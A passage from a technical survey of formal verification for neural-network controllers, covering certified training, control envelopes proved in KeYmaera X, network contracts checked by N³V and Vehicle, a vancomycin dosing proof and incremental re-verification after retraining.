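
Training can also make a controller easier for other tools to analyse. The 2026 reachability competition included a benchmark designed to test this. A simple robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must reach a square around (0, 0) after 6 seconds without hitting an obstacle. The benchmark has two controllers with the same structure, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. The other was trained using whole sets of states, so that it learned to behave well throughout each set.

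Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA verified the controller trained on sets in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds. CORA also had to split the starting set repeatedly for the ordinary controller. CROWN-Reach took 22 seconds with 25 pieces for the controller trained on sets, and 135 seconds with 640 pieces for the ordinary one. JuliaReach verified only the controller trained on sets, in 7.6 seconds.

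The three tools use different methods, so the advantage probably isn't an artifact of any one of them. Its size clearly depends on the tool, though, and the evidence comes from a single pair of controllers. The proofs also cover only 6 seconds, because neither controller has a certificate.

The same idea works for certificates. In *certified training*, the verifier's bounds become part of the training objective. The training data consists of boxes as well as single states, and the program adjusts the weights to improve the worst-case bound over each box. If a box remains inconclusive, the program splits it and continues. To adjust the weights, the program has to calculate how each one affects the bounds. It can do this with α,β-CROWN, which computes its bounds with ordinary tensor operations, but not with dReal, which doesn't provide this information.

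In the toy system, the bound over [0.2, 0.5] was 0.02, so the proof needed a split. If training changes the controller from *−2x* to *−3x* and the error stays the same, the bound becomes −0.16 + 0.1 = −0.06, and the proof succeeds without one. For a model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the tutorial reports that the result of certified training was five times faster to verify than the result of training with counterexamples.

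### When training finds no certificate

The loop may never succeed. Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, because a random controller may make the system unstable, and then *V* cannot decrease. They therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that engineers compute from a linear approximation of the plant. They then train *V* for that controller, and finally train both together.

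Li and colleagues observed a related failure, in which counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them when it lacks a good starting point. They argue that earlier methods were hard to apply to a new system without expert knowledge because they needed carefully tuned initial controllers. Their method first produces a nearly working controller and certificate, then refines the pair in the counterexample loop.

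These methods therefore replace some of the proof work with training work. An engineer has to choose the network structures, the training region, the margins and the weight of each objective. Vertovec and colleagues call learning a candidate barrier function "inherently challenging and somewhat heuristic", and used an automatic search to tune their settings. As with the settings of reachability tools, a bad choice can't produce a false proof. But when a run fails, the engineer can't tell whether the controller is unsafe, no certificate of that form exists, or the training went badly.

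### How large the safe region is

A valid certificate may cover only a small region. If the region where *V* is low is round and just fits inside the verified box, it fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 8% in six. A long, narrow region can fill even less.

The choice of box and training states also matters. In a cart-pole system, which has four state variables, Li and colleagues' final region took up less than 1% of the training box, so random sampling would almost always have picked states outside it. Their method instead takes states from both sides of the region's current boundary. It also simulates runs and expands the box to include the farthest states from which the system still returns.

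Their regions had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. In six dimensions, a 150,000-fold increase in volume would correspond to a region about seven times as wide in every direction. That is still a large enough gain to show that much of the earlier limitation came from the training method and not from the physics.

### Performance and existing controllers

A controller that is easy to certify may perform worse at its job. In the toy system, changing *−2x* to *−3x* simplified the proof but made the controller push harder, which could use more fuel or reduce comfort. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's joint phase, the training objective rewards only the Lyapunov conditions, so it doesn't penalize the controller for getting worse in other ways. Their controller also starts as a copy of a linear one, so an engineer who chose a neural network for its performance may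 lose some of that benefit. In the navigation benchmark, both controllers reach the goal safely, but the specification sets no requirements for energy use or smoothness, so the result doesn't show whether performance suffered.

Many companies will already have a controller they don't want to retrain. They can keep its weights fixed and train only the certificate, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do in their middle phase. They can also propose an invariant themselves and let software check it. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) made this check much faster by dividing it between two tools.

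In Zhou and Tripakis's example, a network steers an object in two dimensions. The proposed invariant is a rectangle, and the software must prove that every step that starts in the rectangle also ends in it. When they gave the whole question to the SMT solver Z3, the proof took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons and 20 minutes for one with two layers of 56. For every larger network they tried, Z3 reached the one-hour time limit without finishing.

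Their method instead uses a network verifier to bound the network's actions over the rectangle. Z3 then checks whether the plant could leave the rectangle under any of those actions. If the result is inconclusive, the program cuts the rectangle into smaller ones and repeats both steps on each. The program has to keep track of which actions go with which positions. For example, the network might always move right near the left edge and left near the right edge. If the program kept only the overall range of actions, Z3 would also consider a move left from the left edge and would report a violation that can't happen.

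With this method, networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons took between 2 and 5 seconds. Zhou and Tripakis tested 18 separately trained networks, half of them in a version with random variation in the size of each movement, and used the same human-guessed rectangle for all of them. The software proved that 17 networks keep the object inside the rectangle and showed that the other one doesn't.

A rectangle was easy to guess because the state consisted only of a position. Once the state includes velocity, a box generally fails, since an object moving outward at the edge of the box will leave before the controller can stop it. The invariant then has to exclude high outward speeds near the edge. An expert, a training loop or, more recently, a language model can work out the right limits.

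## Proving the physics once and checking each network against it

Teuber and colleagues have an expert work out safe limits for position and speed only once. Using symbols instead of particular numbers, the expert proves which actions keep the plant safe in each state. Each network then needs only an automatic check that it always chooses one of those actions.

The rule that gives the safe actions is called a control envelope. It leaves the choice among those actions to the controller, so many different controllers can satisfy it. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) point out in *CESAR* that one proof can therefore cover several controllers built for different goals. The envelope also needs to model only the parts of a controller that matter for safety, which helps when the full controller is too complex to verify directly.

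### A braking car

Suppose a car is *d* metres from a stop line and approaching it at *v* metres per second. At least once every *T* seconds, its controller chooses to brake at rate *B* or accelerate at rate *A*. The car is safe as long as *d* never becomes negative. Kabra and colleagues use almost the same model for a train that must stop before a given point on the track, as do Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*.

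A car that brakes at rate *B* needs *v²/(2B)* metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with *B = 5*, that is 40 metres. But a car exactly 40 metres from the line must not accelerate, because the controller might not act again for *T* seconds. In that time the car travels *Tv + AT²/2* metres and its speed rises to *v + AT*, so it then needs a longer distance to stop. Accelerating is safe only if

*d ≥ Tv + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)*

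Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

*d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)*

With *A = 2* and *T = 0.1*, the right-hand side is 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 metres. Between 40 and 42.8 metres, the car can still stop in time but must not accelerate.

In dL, the expert writes the envelope and the plant as two short programs, where "guard" stands for the last inequality:

- controller: *a := −B ∪ (?guard; a := A)*
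- plant: *t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}*

The symbol ∪ means that either side may happen. The question mark is a test, so the car can accelerate only when the guard is true. Inside the braces, a prime (′) means a rate of change, and the conditions after "&" limit the motion to at most *T* seconds and rule out driving backward. The motion may end before *T* seconds, so the proof covers controllers that react sooner than required or at irregular times.

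The invariant is *d ≥ v²/(2B)*, which means that the car can still stop before the line. It implies safety, because a braking distance is never negative. To show that no control period can break it, the expert considers the two actions:

- While the car brakes, *d* and the braking distance both shrink at rate *v*. The difference between them stays constant, so the invariant remains true.
- While the car accelerates, the difference shrinks. The guard ensures that it is still at least zero after *T* seconds, so it is also at least zero at every earlier moment.

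KeYmaera X breaks this argument into small steps. It replaces a claim about "brake or accelerate" with one claim for each action, and a claim about two programs in sequence with a nested claim. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes how these replacements continue until only arithmetic is left, which a trusted decision procedure settles. For the braking case, it is enough to show that the rate of change of *d − v²/(2B)* is zero, without solving the differential equations.

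Because *A*, *B* and *T* remain symbols, the proof holds for all positive values. If the brakes are weaker and *B* is 4, the engineer puts 4 into the inequality and gets 53.0 metres without redoing the proof.

### From the envelope to a network contract

A network verifier works on formulas about inputs and outputs, not on dL programs. The method that Mitsch and Platzer (2016) present in *ModelPlex* turns the controller program into such a formula. It relates the state before the controller acts to the state just afterwards. If *a⁺* is the acceleration the controller chooses, the formula for the car is

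*a⁺ = −B, or (a⁺ = A and guard)*

The program's choice becomes an "or" in the formula, its test becomes a condition, and each assignment becomes an equation. The full formula also requires that *d* and *v* stay the same while the controller computes an action, since a controller can't move the car instantly. ModelPlex derives the formula with dL's proof rules, so the envelope allows any action that satisfies it. Engineers can also use the formula as a monitor by evaluating it while the car is driving.

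Many networks output a number instead of choosing between two actions. For these networks, the envelope can allow any acceleration from *−B* to *A*. As long as the car doesn't stop within the control period, the guard applies with *a⁺* in place of *A*. For example, at 20 metres per second and 41 metres from the line, the network must brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared or more.

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, combines the ModelPlex formula with the invariant to form the network contract:

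*if d ≥ v²/(2B), then the network's output a⁺ satisfies the ModelPlex formula*

The contract covers only states in the invariant, because a car outside it can't stop in time whatever the network does. The verifier searches for a state in the invariant where the network's output violates the formula. If it proves that none exists, a theorem guarantees that a car controlled by this network is safe for unlimited time.

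The theorem's proof is an induction over control periods. The car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. By the contract, the network's action satisfies the ModelPlex formula, so the envelope allows it. The plant responds the same way whether the action comes from the network or the envelope. The expert has already proved that after any action the envelope allows, the car remains safe and the invariant still holds. The same reasoning therefore applies to every later period.

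Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a dL program that behaves exactly like it. They then show that every run of the system with the network is also a run of the system with the envelope. The theorem covers networks with almost any common type of neuron, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

A network trained only on speeds up to 50 may behave badly at 200, so engineers can restrict the contract to the ranges used in training. The guarantee then covers the system only while its variables stay within those ranges.

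### Turning curves into straight lines

The contract contains terms such as *v²*, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and these must be written as one set of input conditions and a list of forbidden outputs. Teuber and colleagues built a procedure called Mosaic that splits a contract into queries these verifiers accept, and a tool called N³V that implements it for ReLU networks.

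Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. In the car example with *B = 5*, the braking distance is *v²/10*. For speeds between 10 and 20, it lies between *3v − 22.5* and *3v − 20*. The verifier can therefore check all states with *d ≥ 3v − 22.5*. These include every state in the invariant for those speeds, as well as some states from which the car can't stop in time, such as *v = 20* and *d = 38*.

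Mosaic then divides the input space into non-overlapping regions and writes one query per region, covering all the outputs forbidden there. This avoids analysing the same region again for each forbidden output. In the hardest aircraft example, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while simply expanding the contract into separate cases could have produced up to 39 trillion cases.

When the verifier finds a violation, the cause may be the straight-line approximation rather than the network. To find out, N³V takes the region around the violation in which no neuron switches between active and inactive. The network is a single linear function within this region, so an SMT solver can check the original curved condition there without representing thousands of weights. If the solver finds no real violation, N³V discards the region and continues.

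For ReLU networks and contracts built from polynomials, this procedure always reaches a correct verdict given enough time, whereas the reachability tools often return "unknown". But the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the largest networks Teuber and colleagues verified had 270.

### Retraining a cruise control

Teuber and colleagues first tried the method on a cruise control. Its invariant is like the braking car's, with distance and speed measured relative to the car in front. They set both the acceleration and braking limits to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times gravitational acceleration, so the example is more a test of the method than a realistic model of a car.

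N³V found that a network with four layers of 64 neurons chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations confirmed that some of these led to crashes. The researchers retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in regions where N³V had found violations. The final network met the contract except at distances below 0.08, where the cars were almost touching. A backup controller that brakes hard can cover those states. The check took about two minutes, and the proof about the physics didn't change.

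The researchers also ran four reachability tools on 0.009% of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the system was safe for 0.1 seconds, and the other three did not determine whether it was safe. This comparison used the tools that competed in 2022. The results also depend on how well the researchers configured other teams' tools, although they tried 4 to 12 configurations of each.

### Advice to pilots

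The strongest example of reuse involves ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) identifies the positions in which the system's advice to pilots is safe, and proves the result in dL. Teuber and colleagues reused that paper's envelope and invariant to check neural networks that give similar advice.

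Each piece of advice the pilot may already have received has its own network, with six layers of 45 neurons. The analysis covered every situation in which the other aircraft flies level, the height difference is at most 8,000 feet, and a collision is between 6 and 40 seconds away.

| Previous advice | Result | Computing time | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
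| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

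Only two of the eight networks passed. In one of the failures, the pilot has been told to climb, and the network advises a descent that leads to a near-collision six seconds later. In the unsafe cases, the first violation took between 2 and 83 minutes to find, and most of the computing time went into finding every region with violations.

The two positive results are also limited. They leave out the "clear of conflict" output, which the network gives when the pilot needs no advice. When the researchers searched cases in which the other aircraft was climbing or descending, they found violations for these two networks as well.

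The same paper shows why testing can't replace the check. The researchers trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and again adapted an older proof about the physics. The Zeppelin didn't crash in 30,000 test steps, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare in the random wind used for training and testing that the network hadn't learned to handle them.

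### A car on a highway

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (April 2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer applied the method to a problem set by the organisers of the ABZ 2025 conference, who had published a written specification for a self-driving car on a highway, along with a simulator. The proof covers a single lane with another car ahead or behind, and the network check focuses on the case where the other car is ahead.

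That car may brake at any time, possibly harder than the self-driving car can, so the envelope compares where the two cars would stop. Suppose both drive at 30 metres per second, the car in front might brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the self-driving car can count on only 5. The car in front would stop in 56 metres and the self-driving car in 90, so the gap must be more than 34 metres plus a car's length. The envelope adds a distance for the reaction time, using the same term *(A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)* as in the braking-car example.

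KeYmaera X checked the safety proof for this case in 15 seconds, expanding the researchers' proof script into about 21,000 elementary steps. The network outputs three scores, for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the software picks the action with the highest. To connect the envelope to the network, the researchers had to extend the envelope to this setup and then simplify the ModelPlex formula until N³V could use it. The script that proves the simplification correct is almost four times as long as the one for the main safety proof.

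Neither network they tested passed. N³V took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions with violations for the first network. The researchers simulated one starting point from each region and got 538 crashes in the standard simulator, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. The simulator's other cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond when they do.

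For the second network, the researchers made the car in front start an emergency stop with a probability of 15% in each control period. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with emergency stops, but N³V still found 11,059 regions with violations in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in the standard simulator and 8,713 with emergency stops. Of these crashes, 221 occurred even when the car braked fully, which contradicts the proof. The simulator's coarse time steps caused them, and they disappeared with finer steps, but the network's own choice of action still led to a crash in almost all of the 221 cases.

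The simulator also did not match its written specification. Under the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's standard setup it lowered the car's target speed by 5. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. Such mismatches between a model and the system it describes can easily go unnoticed. The researchers avoided this one by training new networks with a different setup.

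### The expert's share of the work

The approach saves the most work when someone has already proved a suitable envelope, as in the aircraft example. Otherwise, an expert has to find one, and most first designs are wrong. Kabra and colleagues observe that engineers are good at describing a system and its possible actions, but that finding the exact conditions for safe control takes insight and creativity.

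Schmidt, Zawadzki and Platzer, who worked on ACAS X, report that companies rarely design industrial systems with verification in mind, and that communicating with engineering teams can be hard.

Software can take over part of the search. With CESAR, a tool built by Kabra and colleagues, the user supplies the differential equations, the possible actions and the safety condition, and leaves the guards and the invariant blank. For the train, CESAR first finds the states from which braking forever keeps the train safe, which gives the invariant. It then works out when accelerating for one control period preserves that invariant, which gives the guard. It can also prove that no less restrictive envelope exists. Its main limit is the decision procedure for arithmetic, which can take doubly exponential time. One benchmark finished in 26 seconds when CESAR simplified formulas along the way, but timed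 out after 20 minutes when it didn't.

Hellwig and colleagues instead use a fast reachability tool to compute the envelope. The tool searches for a set of states from which some allowed action always leads back into the set. KeYmaera X then certifies the result, so nobody has to trust the reachability tool. But the envelope consists of particular numbers, so changing the brakes or the control period would require a new computation.

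### When the envelope is too strict

A network can fail the check even though it would never cause an accident. Suppose the expert assumes the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but it brakes at 8. At 20 metres per second, the car could safely accelerate from 27.5 metres away, but the envelope requires 42.8 metres. A network that accelerates from 41 metres away would therefore fail the check despite being safe. Engineers might then retrain it to be more cautious than necessary, or give up on the proof.

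Feng and colleagues address this by leaving quantities such as the actual braking strength unknown in the proof and estimating them while the system runs. As measurements accumulate, the bounds tighten and the envelope allows more actions. This suits a monitor, which can use the latest bounds each time it checks an action. But a network verified before it runs has to be safe under the bounds the engineers assumed when they verified it.

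### Two proofs joined on paper

KeYmaera X checks the proof about the physics, and N³V checks the network. The theorem that combines the two results is proved on paper, in an appendix to Teuber and colleagues' article. Prebet and colleagues did more of the work in KeYmaera X, including proving that their simplified formula is equivalent to the original, but they still rely on the same theorem and on N³V's result.

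N³V relies on a network verifier, an SMT solver and a third program for propositional logic. A bug in any of them, or a mistake in passing a formula from one program to another, could lead engineers to accept an unsafe network even though the proof about the physics is correct. Vehicle lets a theorem prover itself combine the physics proof with the network verification result. However, Teuber and colleagues note that it could import only linear network properties, which rules out contracts that include a braking distance.

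## Reusing proofs across provers, products and retrained networks

The theorem prover and the network verifier must use the same network contract before software can combine a proof about the physics with a check of the network. Training requires the contract too, because networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone. Engineers have usually written it three times, once for each kind of program, and judged for themselves whether the versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle so that engineers only have to write the contract once.

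### One contract for several tools

Separate versions can easily become inconsistent. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues describe problems with VNN-LIB, the standard input format for network verifiers. VNN-LIB had no way to define a term and reuse it, so a property of an image classifier that takes one line of mathematics could fill a couple of thousand lines. The format also lacked a formal semantics, an exact definition of what each file means.

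In Vehicle, an engineer writes the car's contract in metres, together with the formula that rescales the sensor readings. The compiler turns this short file into three products:

- For training, it produces a penalty that the training program can add to its usual objective, so that violating the contract counts against the network.
- For the network verifier Marabou, it produces queries about the rescaled inputs.
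- For a theorem prover, it produces a file that treats the network as an unknown function and states the contract as an assumption about it.

The network's weights therefore never enter the theorem prover.

In their 2026 article, Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle from one theorem prover, Agda, to four. One difficulty was that Agda and Rocq separate conditions that a program can evaluate, such as *x ≤ 0*, from statements that need a proof, such as "the output is below 5 for every input". Vehicle's users write both the same way. The compiler infers from context which kind each one must be and produces an intermediate version that takes little extra code to translate for each prover.

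The table shows how many lines of code each prover needed. Tensors are the arrays of numbers that networks take in and put out.

| Prover | Tensor library | Rest of the library | Translator in Vehicle | Detects a changed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | 192 | 204 | 772 | yes |
| Rocq | 939 | 219 | 720 | yes |
| Isabelle | 783 (already existed) | 178 | 981 | no |
| Imandra | 1,055 | 684 | 862 | no |

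All four provers share the roughly 64,000 lines of code that connect to training and verification software, so adding another takes comparatively little work.

However, Vehicle translates only the contract, not the proof about the physics, so Daggitt and colleagues had to write a separate proof of the crosswind theorem for each of the four provers. The fingerprint that detects a retrained network works only in Agda and Rocq, so users of the other two have to keep track of the network file themselves.

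Vehicle can now express nonlinear contracts, such as those involving a braking distance. But the verifiers that can check these contracts do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, the newer standard that Vehicle needs to connect to them. CAISAR, a similar language, works with more network verifiers than Vehicle but has no connection to theorem provers.

### The crosswind proof

The proof that the car stays on the road shows why one contract is enough. Let *y* be the difference between the network's output and the ideal output, so that *N(s′, s) = s − 2s′ + y*. The contract guarantees that *y* lies between −1.25 and 1.25.

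Let two dashes mark the values one step later, and let *a′* be the next wind shift. The next position is

*p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = p′ + (v + w′) + N(s′, s) + a′*

The network can't measure the wind. But *v + w′* is exactly the distance the car has just moved sideways, *p′ − p*, and two sensor readings reveal this distance approximately. Substituting it, along with the network's output, gives

*p″ = 2p′ − p + s − 2s′ + y + a′*

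Each reading is a position plus an error, so *s = p + e* and *s′ = p′ + e′*. The positions cancel, leaving

*p″ = a′ + e − 2e′ + y*

The wind shift is at most 1 in size, the errors contribute at most 0.25 + 0.5, and *y* contributes less than 1.25. The next position is therefore less than 3 from the centre line. The wind speed no longer appears in the equation, so the result holds however strong the wind becomes.

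The contract applies only if both readings are within 3.25 of zero. This is true whenever the last two positions were on the road, because each reading is off by at most 0.25. So if two consecutive positions are on the road, the next one is too, and by induction the car never leaves the road.

The induction also needs a safe start. If position, velocity, wind speed and sensor reading all start at zero, the first wind shift moves the car at most 1 from the centre. After the second step, the car is less than 1 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2.75 away, because the initial reading has no error. But a car that starts at rest in the centre with a wind speed of 5 would be at least 4 from the centre after one step, before the controller could react. In general, the car must start on the road with an accurate reading, and the sum of its position, velocity and wind speed must be between −2 and 2.

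### One proof for many products

The same calculation works with symbols in place of numbers. If the road extends *R* on each side, the wind shifts by at most *A* and the sensor error is at most *E*, the network may miss its ideal output by up to

*R − A − 3E*

For the car, the tolerance is 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. A car model with a better sensor, accurate to 0.1, would have a tolerance of 1.7, and its contract would cover readings only up to 3.1. Any network that meets the old contract also meets the new one, so it needs no new check. A sensor accurate only to 0.3 would reduce the tolerance to 1.1, and the verifier would have to run again.

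Daggitt and colleagues' own crosswind proof uses fixed numbers. Their proof for the vancomycin dosing device uses symbols, so it covers many patients. After a dose *D*, the model gives the drug's concentration in the blood at time *t* as

*C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (exp(−ke·t) − exp(−ka·t))*

Here *ka* is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, *ke* is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and *V* is the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a single peak at time *ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke)* and then falls.

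The device must wait at least that long between doses. Whenever it gives a new one, the drug from every earlier dose is already declining. The total can therefore never exceed the present concentration plus the new dose's peak. This gives the network contract:

*present concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit*

Daggitt and colleagues use one set of values in which *ka* is 4.5, *ke* is 3.5, *V* is 10 and the limit is 30. With these values, a dose *D* adds at most about 0.0415*D* to the concentration, so the network may give a dose of up to about 240 when the concentration is 20. If every dose meets the contract, induction over the number of doses shows that the concentration always stays within the limit.

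The Rocq proof covers every patient for whom the rates, the volume, the limit and the dosing interval are positive, *ka* and *ke* differ, and the interval is long enough. But Marabou needs specific numbers, so it has to be run again for a patient with a different absorption rate. The engineer also has to calculate new numerical bounds on the exponentials beforehand, because Vehicle can't represent exponentials exactly, and Rocq has to confirm those bounds.

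Each Marabou run covers ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, and body temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C. The guarantee doesn't cover a patient whose temperature drops to 36.4 °C, even though that is a healthy temperature.

### What the dosing proof cost and what it adds

The proof is about 1,200 lines of Rocq. It contains roughly 860 calls to tactics, the commands that carry out proof steps, and uses about 200 different items from existing libraries. These include around 100 basic results about algebra and order, 25 about derivatives and 20 about exponentials and logarithms.

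Without these libraries, the project would have been much larger. Agda's standard library has no standard representation of real numbers, so Vehicle replaces them with fractions, which rules out networks that use functions such as tanh. Imandra has real numbers but lacks exponentials, logarithms, limits and derivatives. Isabelle already has most of what the proof needs.

Some of the work will help later projects outside medicine. Daggitt and colleagues had to prove a rule for differentiating the maximum of two functions, and the maintainers of Rocq's mathematics libraries have accepted this result and the new tensor library.

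Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, developed the device into a fuller case study. They generated training data by simulating 50 patients for 24 days, with a dose every 12 hours. They also wrote the rescaling of the network's inputs into the Vehicle file, so the contract refers to ordinary clinical measurements.

A verifier's limitations can affect the contract. To prove that a concentration is *at most* the limit, Marabou would have to search for one strictly above it, and it can't handle strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the contract in two. When the concentration is below 99% of the limit, the predicted peak must stay strictly under the limit. When it is above 99%, the dose must be smaller than a tiny threshold, and the model counts it as zero. With the values above, the physics would still allow a dose of about 7 at a concentration of 29.7,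 but a network that gave that dose would fail the check.

A device for another oral drug could keep the whole Rocq proof, because only the constants change, but it would need its own network and a new verifier run. Doctors usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections, and the concentration then follows a different curve. That curve would require proofs of new facts, but the induction over doses could stay much the same. Sirman and colleagues believe the method would work for many other systems whose response has a single peak, but they have not yet proved a general version.

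The theorem also concerns only overdoses, so a network that never gave more than a trace of the drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

### What survives retraining

A retrained network needs only a new run of the verifier, even if the number and size of its layers have changed, as long as the verifier supports them. But its inputs and outputs must still match the contract. The car's contract describes a function of two sensor readings, so a network that also used a third would need a new contract.

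Rerunning the check takes little human work but can take hours of computing time, as it did for most of the aircraft networks. Researchers have therefore tried to reuse parts of earlier network proofs.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the way a verifier split the problem during branch and bound. It starts with the final pieces from the old network's proof, so it skips the failed attempts on larger pieces. It also removes splits that had helped little. In a small example, a normal run computed bounds for nine pieces. Starting from the old final pieces reduced this to five, and also removing the weak splits reduced it to three.

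IVAN recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so an outdated split can slow it down but can't cause a false proof. Its splits usually refer to particular neurons, so the new network must have the same architecture.

Ugare and colleagues mainly tested networks whose weights they had rounded to save memory. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of small networks that output which way an aircraft should turn, IVAN was 9.5 times faster in total after rounding to 16 bits and 3.1 times faster after rounding to 8 bits. On image classifiers, it was 2.4 times faster on average.

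Larger changes reduced the benefit. When the researchers randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times faster on the five image classifiers they tested. At 10%, it was slower than a fresh run on four of them, and took about 1.75 times as long in the worst case. They note that even the 2% change altered the networks more than typical fine-tuning does. IVAN therefore seems likely to help after a small correction to a controller, but probably not after the controller has learned a substantially different strategy.

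Sometimes the old result still holds without a new search. Suppose a verifier has proved that the car's network misses its ideal output by at most 1.15, which leaves a margin of 0.1. Suppose also that the values entering the last layer form a vector of length at most 5. If engineers change only that layer's weights, the output changes by at most 5 times the size of the weight change, so any change smaller than 0.02 preserves the contract. Ugare and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it covers only changes to the last layer.

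### Training that tries to preserve the proof

Engineers can also make the retrained network more likely to pass. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes a method that keeps a certificate for each property the old network satisfied, recording a region that contains each layer's possible values. The property still holds if each layer of the new network maps the previous region into the next, which an independent program can check one layer at a time. The method uses these certificates to guide retraining, and the paper's examples include an ACAS Xu network. Retraining is likely to preserve the properties but doesn't guarantee them, so engineers still need to check the new network.

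For some controllers, the check is a single calculation. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) considers networks whose internal values are the solution of an equation. After each round of training, optimisation software tests whether the new weights satisfy a matrix inequality. If they do, a theorem proved in advance guarantees stability or a level of performance, however the network was trained. If they don't, the next round of training can penalise the amount of the violation. The theorem never has to be proved again, but it applies only to this type of network.

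### Several questions about one network

Other methods reuse work when the network stays the same and the question changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extended Marabou to record combinations of neuron states that can't occur. For example, if two neurons can't both be active for any input in a range, they can't both be active in part of that range either. This made the verifier up to 1.9 times faster on sequences of related questions, including those that arise when a program repeatedly splits an input range. But retraining changes the network's weights, which may make the recorded combinations possible, so the method can't reuse them for a retrained network.

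*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced a different shortcut. The verifier stores a region of values at a middle layer after proving that every value in it leads to a correct output. If a later question produces only values inside that region at the same layer, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In tests on image classifiers, up to 95% of questions matched a stored region.

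Proof sharing can save little time even when the match rate is high, because the verifier still has to process the earlier layers and compare the regions. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues found that the existing method ranged from 1.91 times faster to 14% slower than ordinary verification. Their tool first tries proof sharing on a sample of questions and turns it off when it seems unlikely to help. Controllers often have only a few layers, which limits how much work the verifier could skip.

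### Changes outside the network

A controller may also need a new proof when its surroundings change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), Lv, Wang and colleagues consider a robot that already has a barrier certificate when a new obstacle appears. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the certificate. If that fails, it changes the controller and certificate together, and as a last resort it retrains both for that area.

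The method also computes which states can cross the edge of the box in either direction, and checks that the barrier condition holds for those steps. Without this check, the two certificates could each be valid in their own area, but the robot could still become unsafe by moving from one area to the other.

On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the method always restored the guarantee, on average within tens of seconds. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the method was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. The method relies on the robot's sensors to locate the obstacle correctly, so the guarantee does not cover an obstacle they miss.

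Engineers can change other components without a new proof if each part has its own contract. The crosswind theorem requires the sensor to be accurate to 0.25, and its model assumes a reading at every step, so any sensor that meets both conditions can replace the original. A sensor that reported half as often would invalidate the proof, even if it were accurate enough.

A change to the control rules may also preserve safety. Suppose engineers tighten the guard so that the car needs five metres more than before to accelerate. Everything the car can do under the new rule was already possible under the old one, so it is still safe. This relationship is called refinement, and the theorem that transfers an envelope's safety to a network also uses it. The engineers only have to prove that the new guard implies the old one. If they loosen the guard instead, they have to prove again that the controller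 preserves the invariant.

When neither argument applies, someone has to repair the old proof, for example by replacing a command that no longer exists or adding steps for a new case. The theorem prover checks the repaired proof from the beginning, so a bad repair can't make a false theorem pass. A software update like the one that affected the Autoware proofs can break a proof without changing the mathematics. The braking car's invariant, *d ≥ v²/(2B)*, would still be correct if every command in its proof stopped working, so an engineer who had recorded it would not need to find it again.

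## Verifying a small monitor instead of the network

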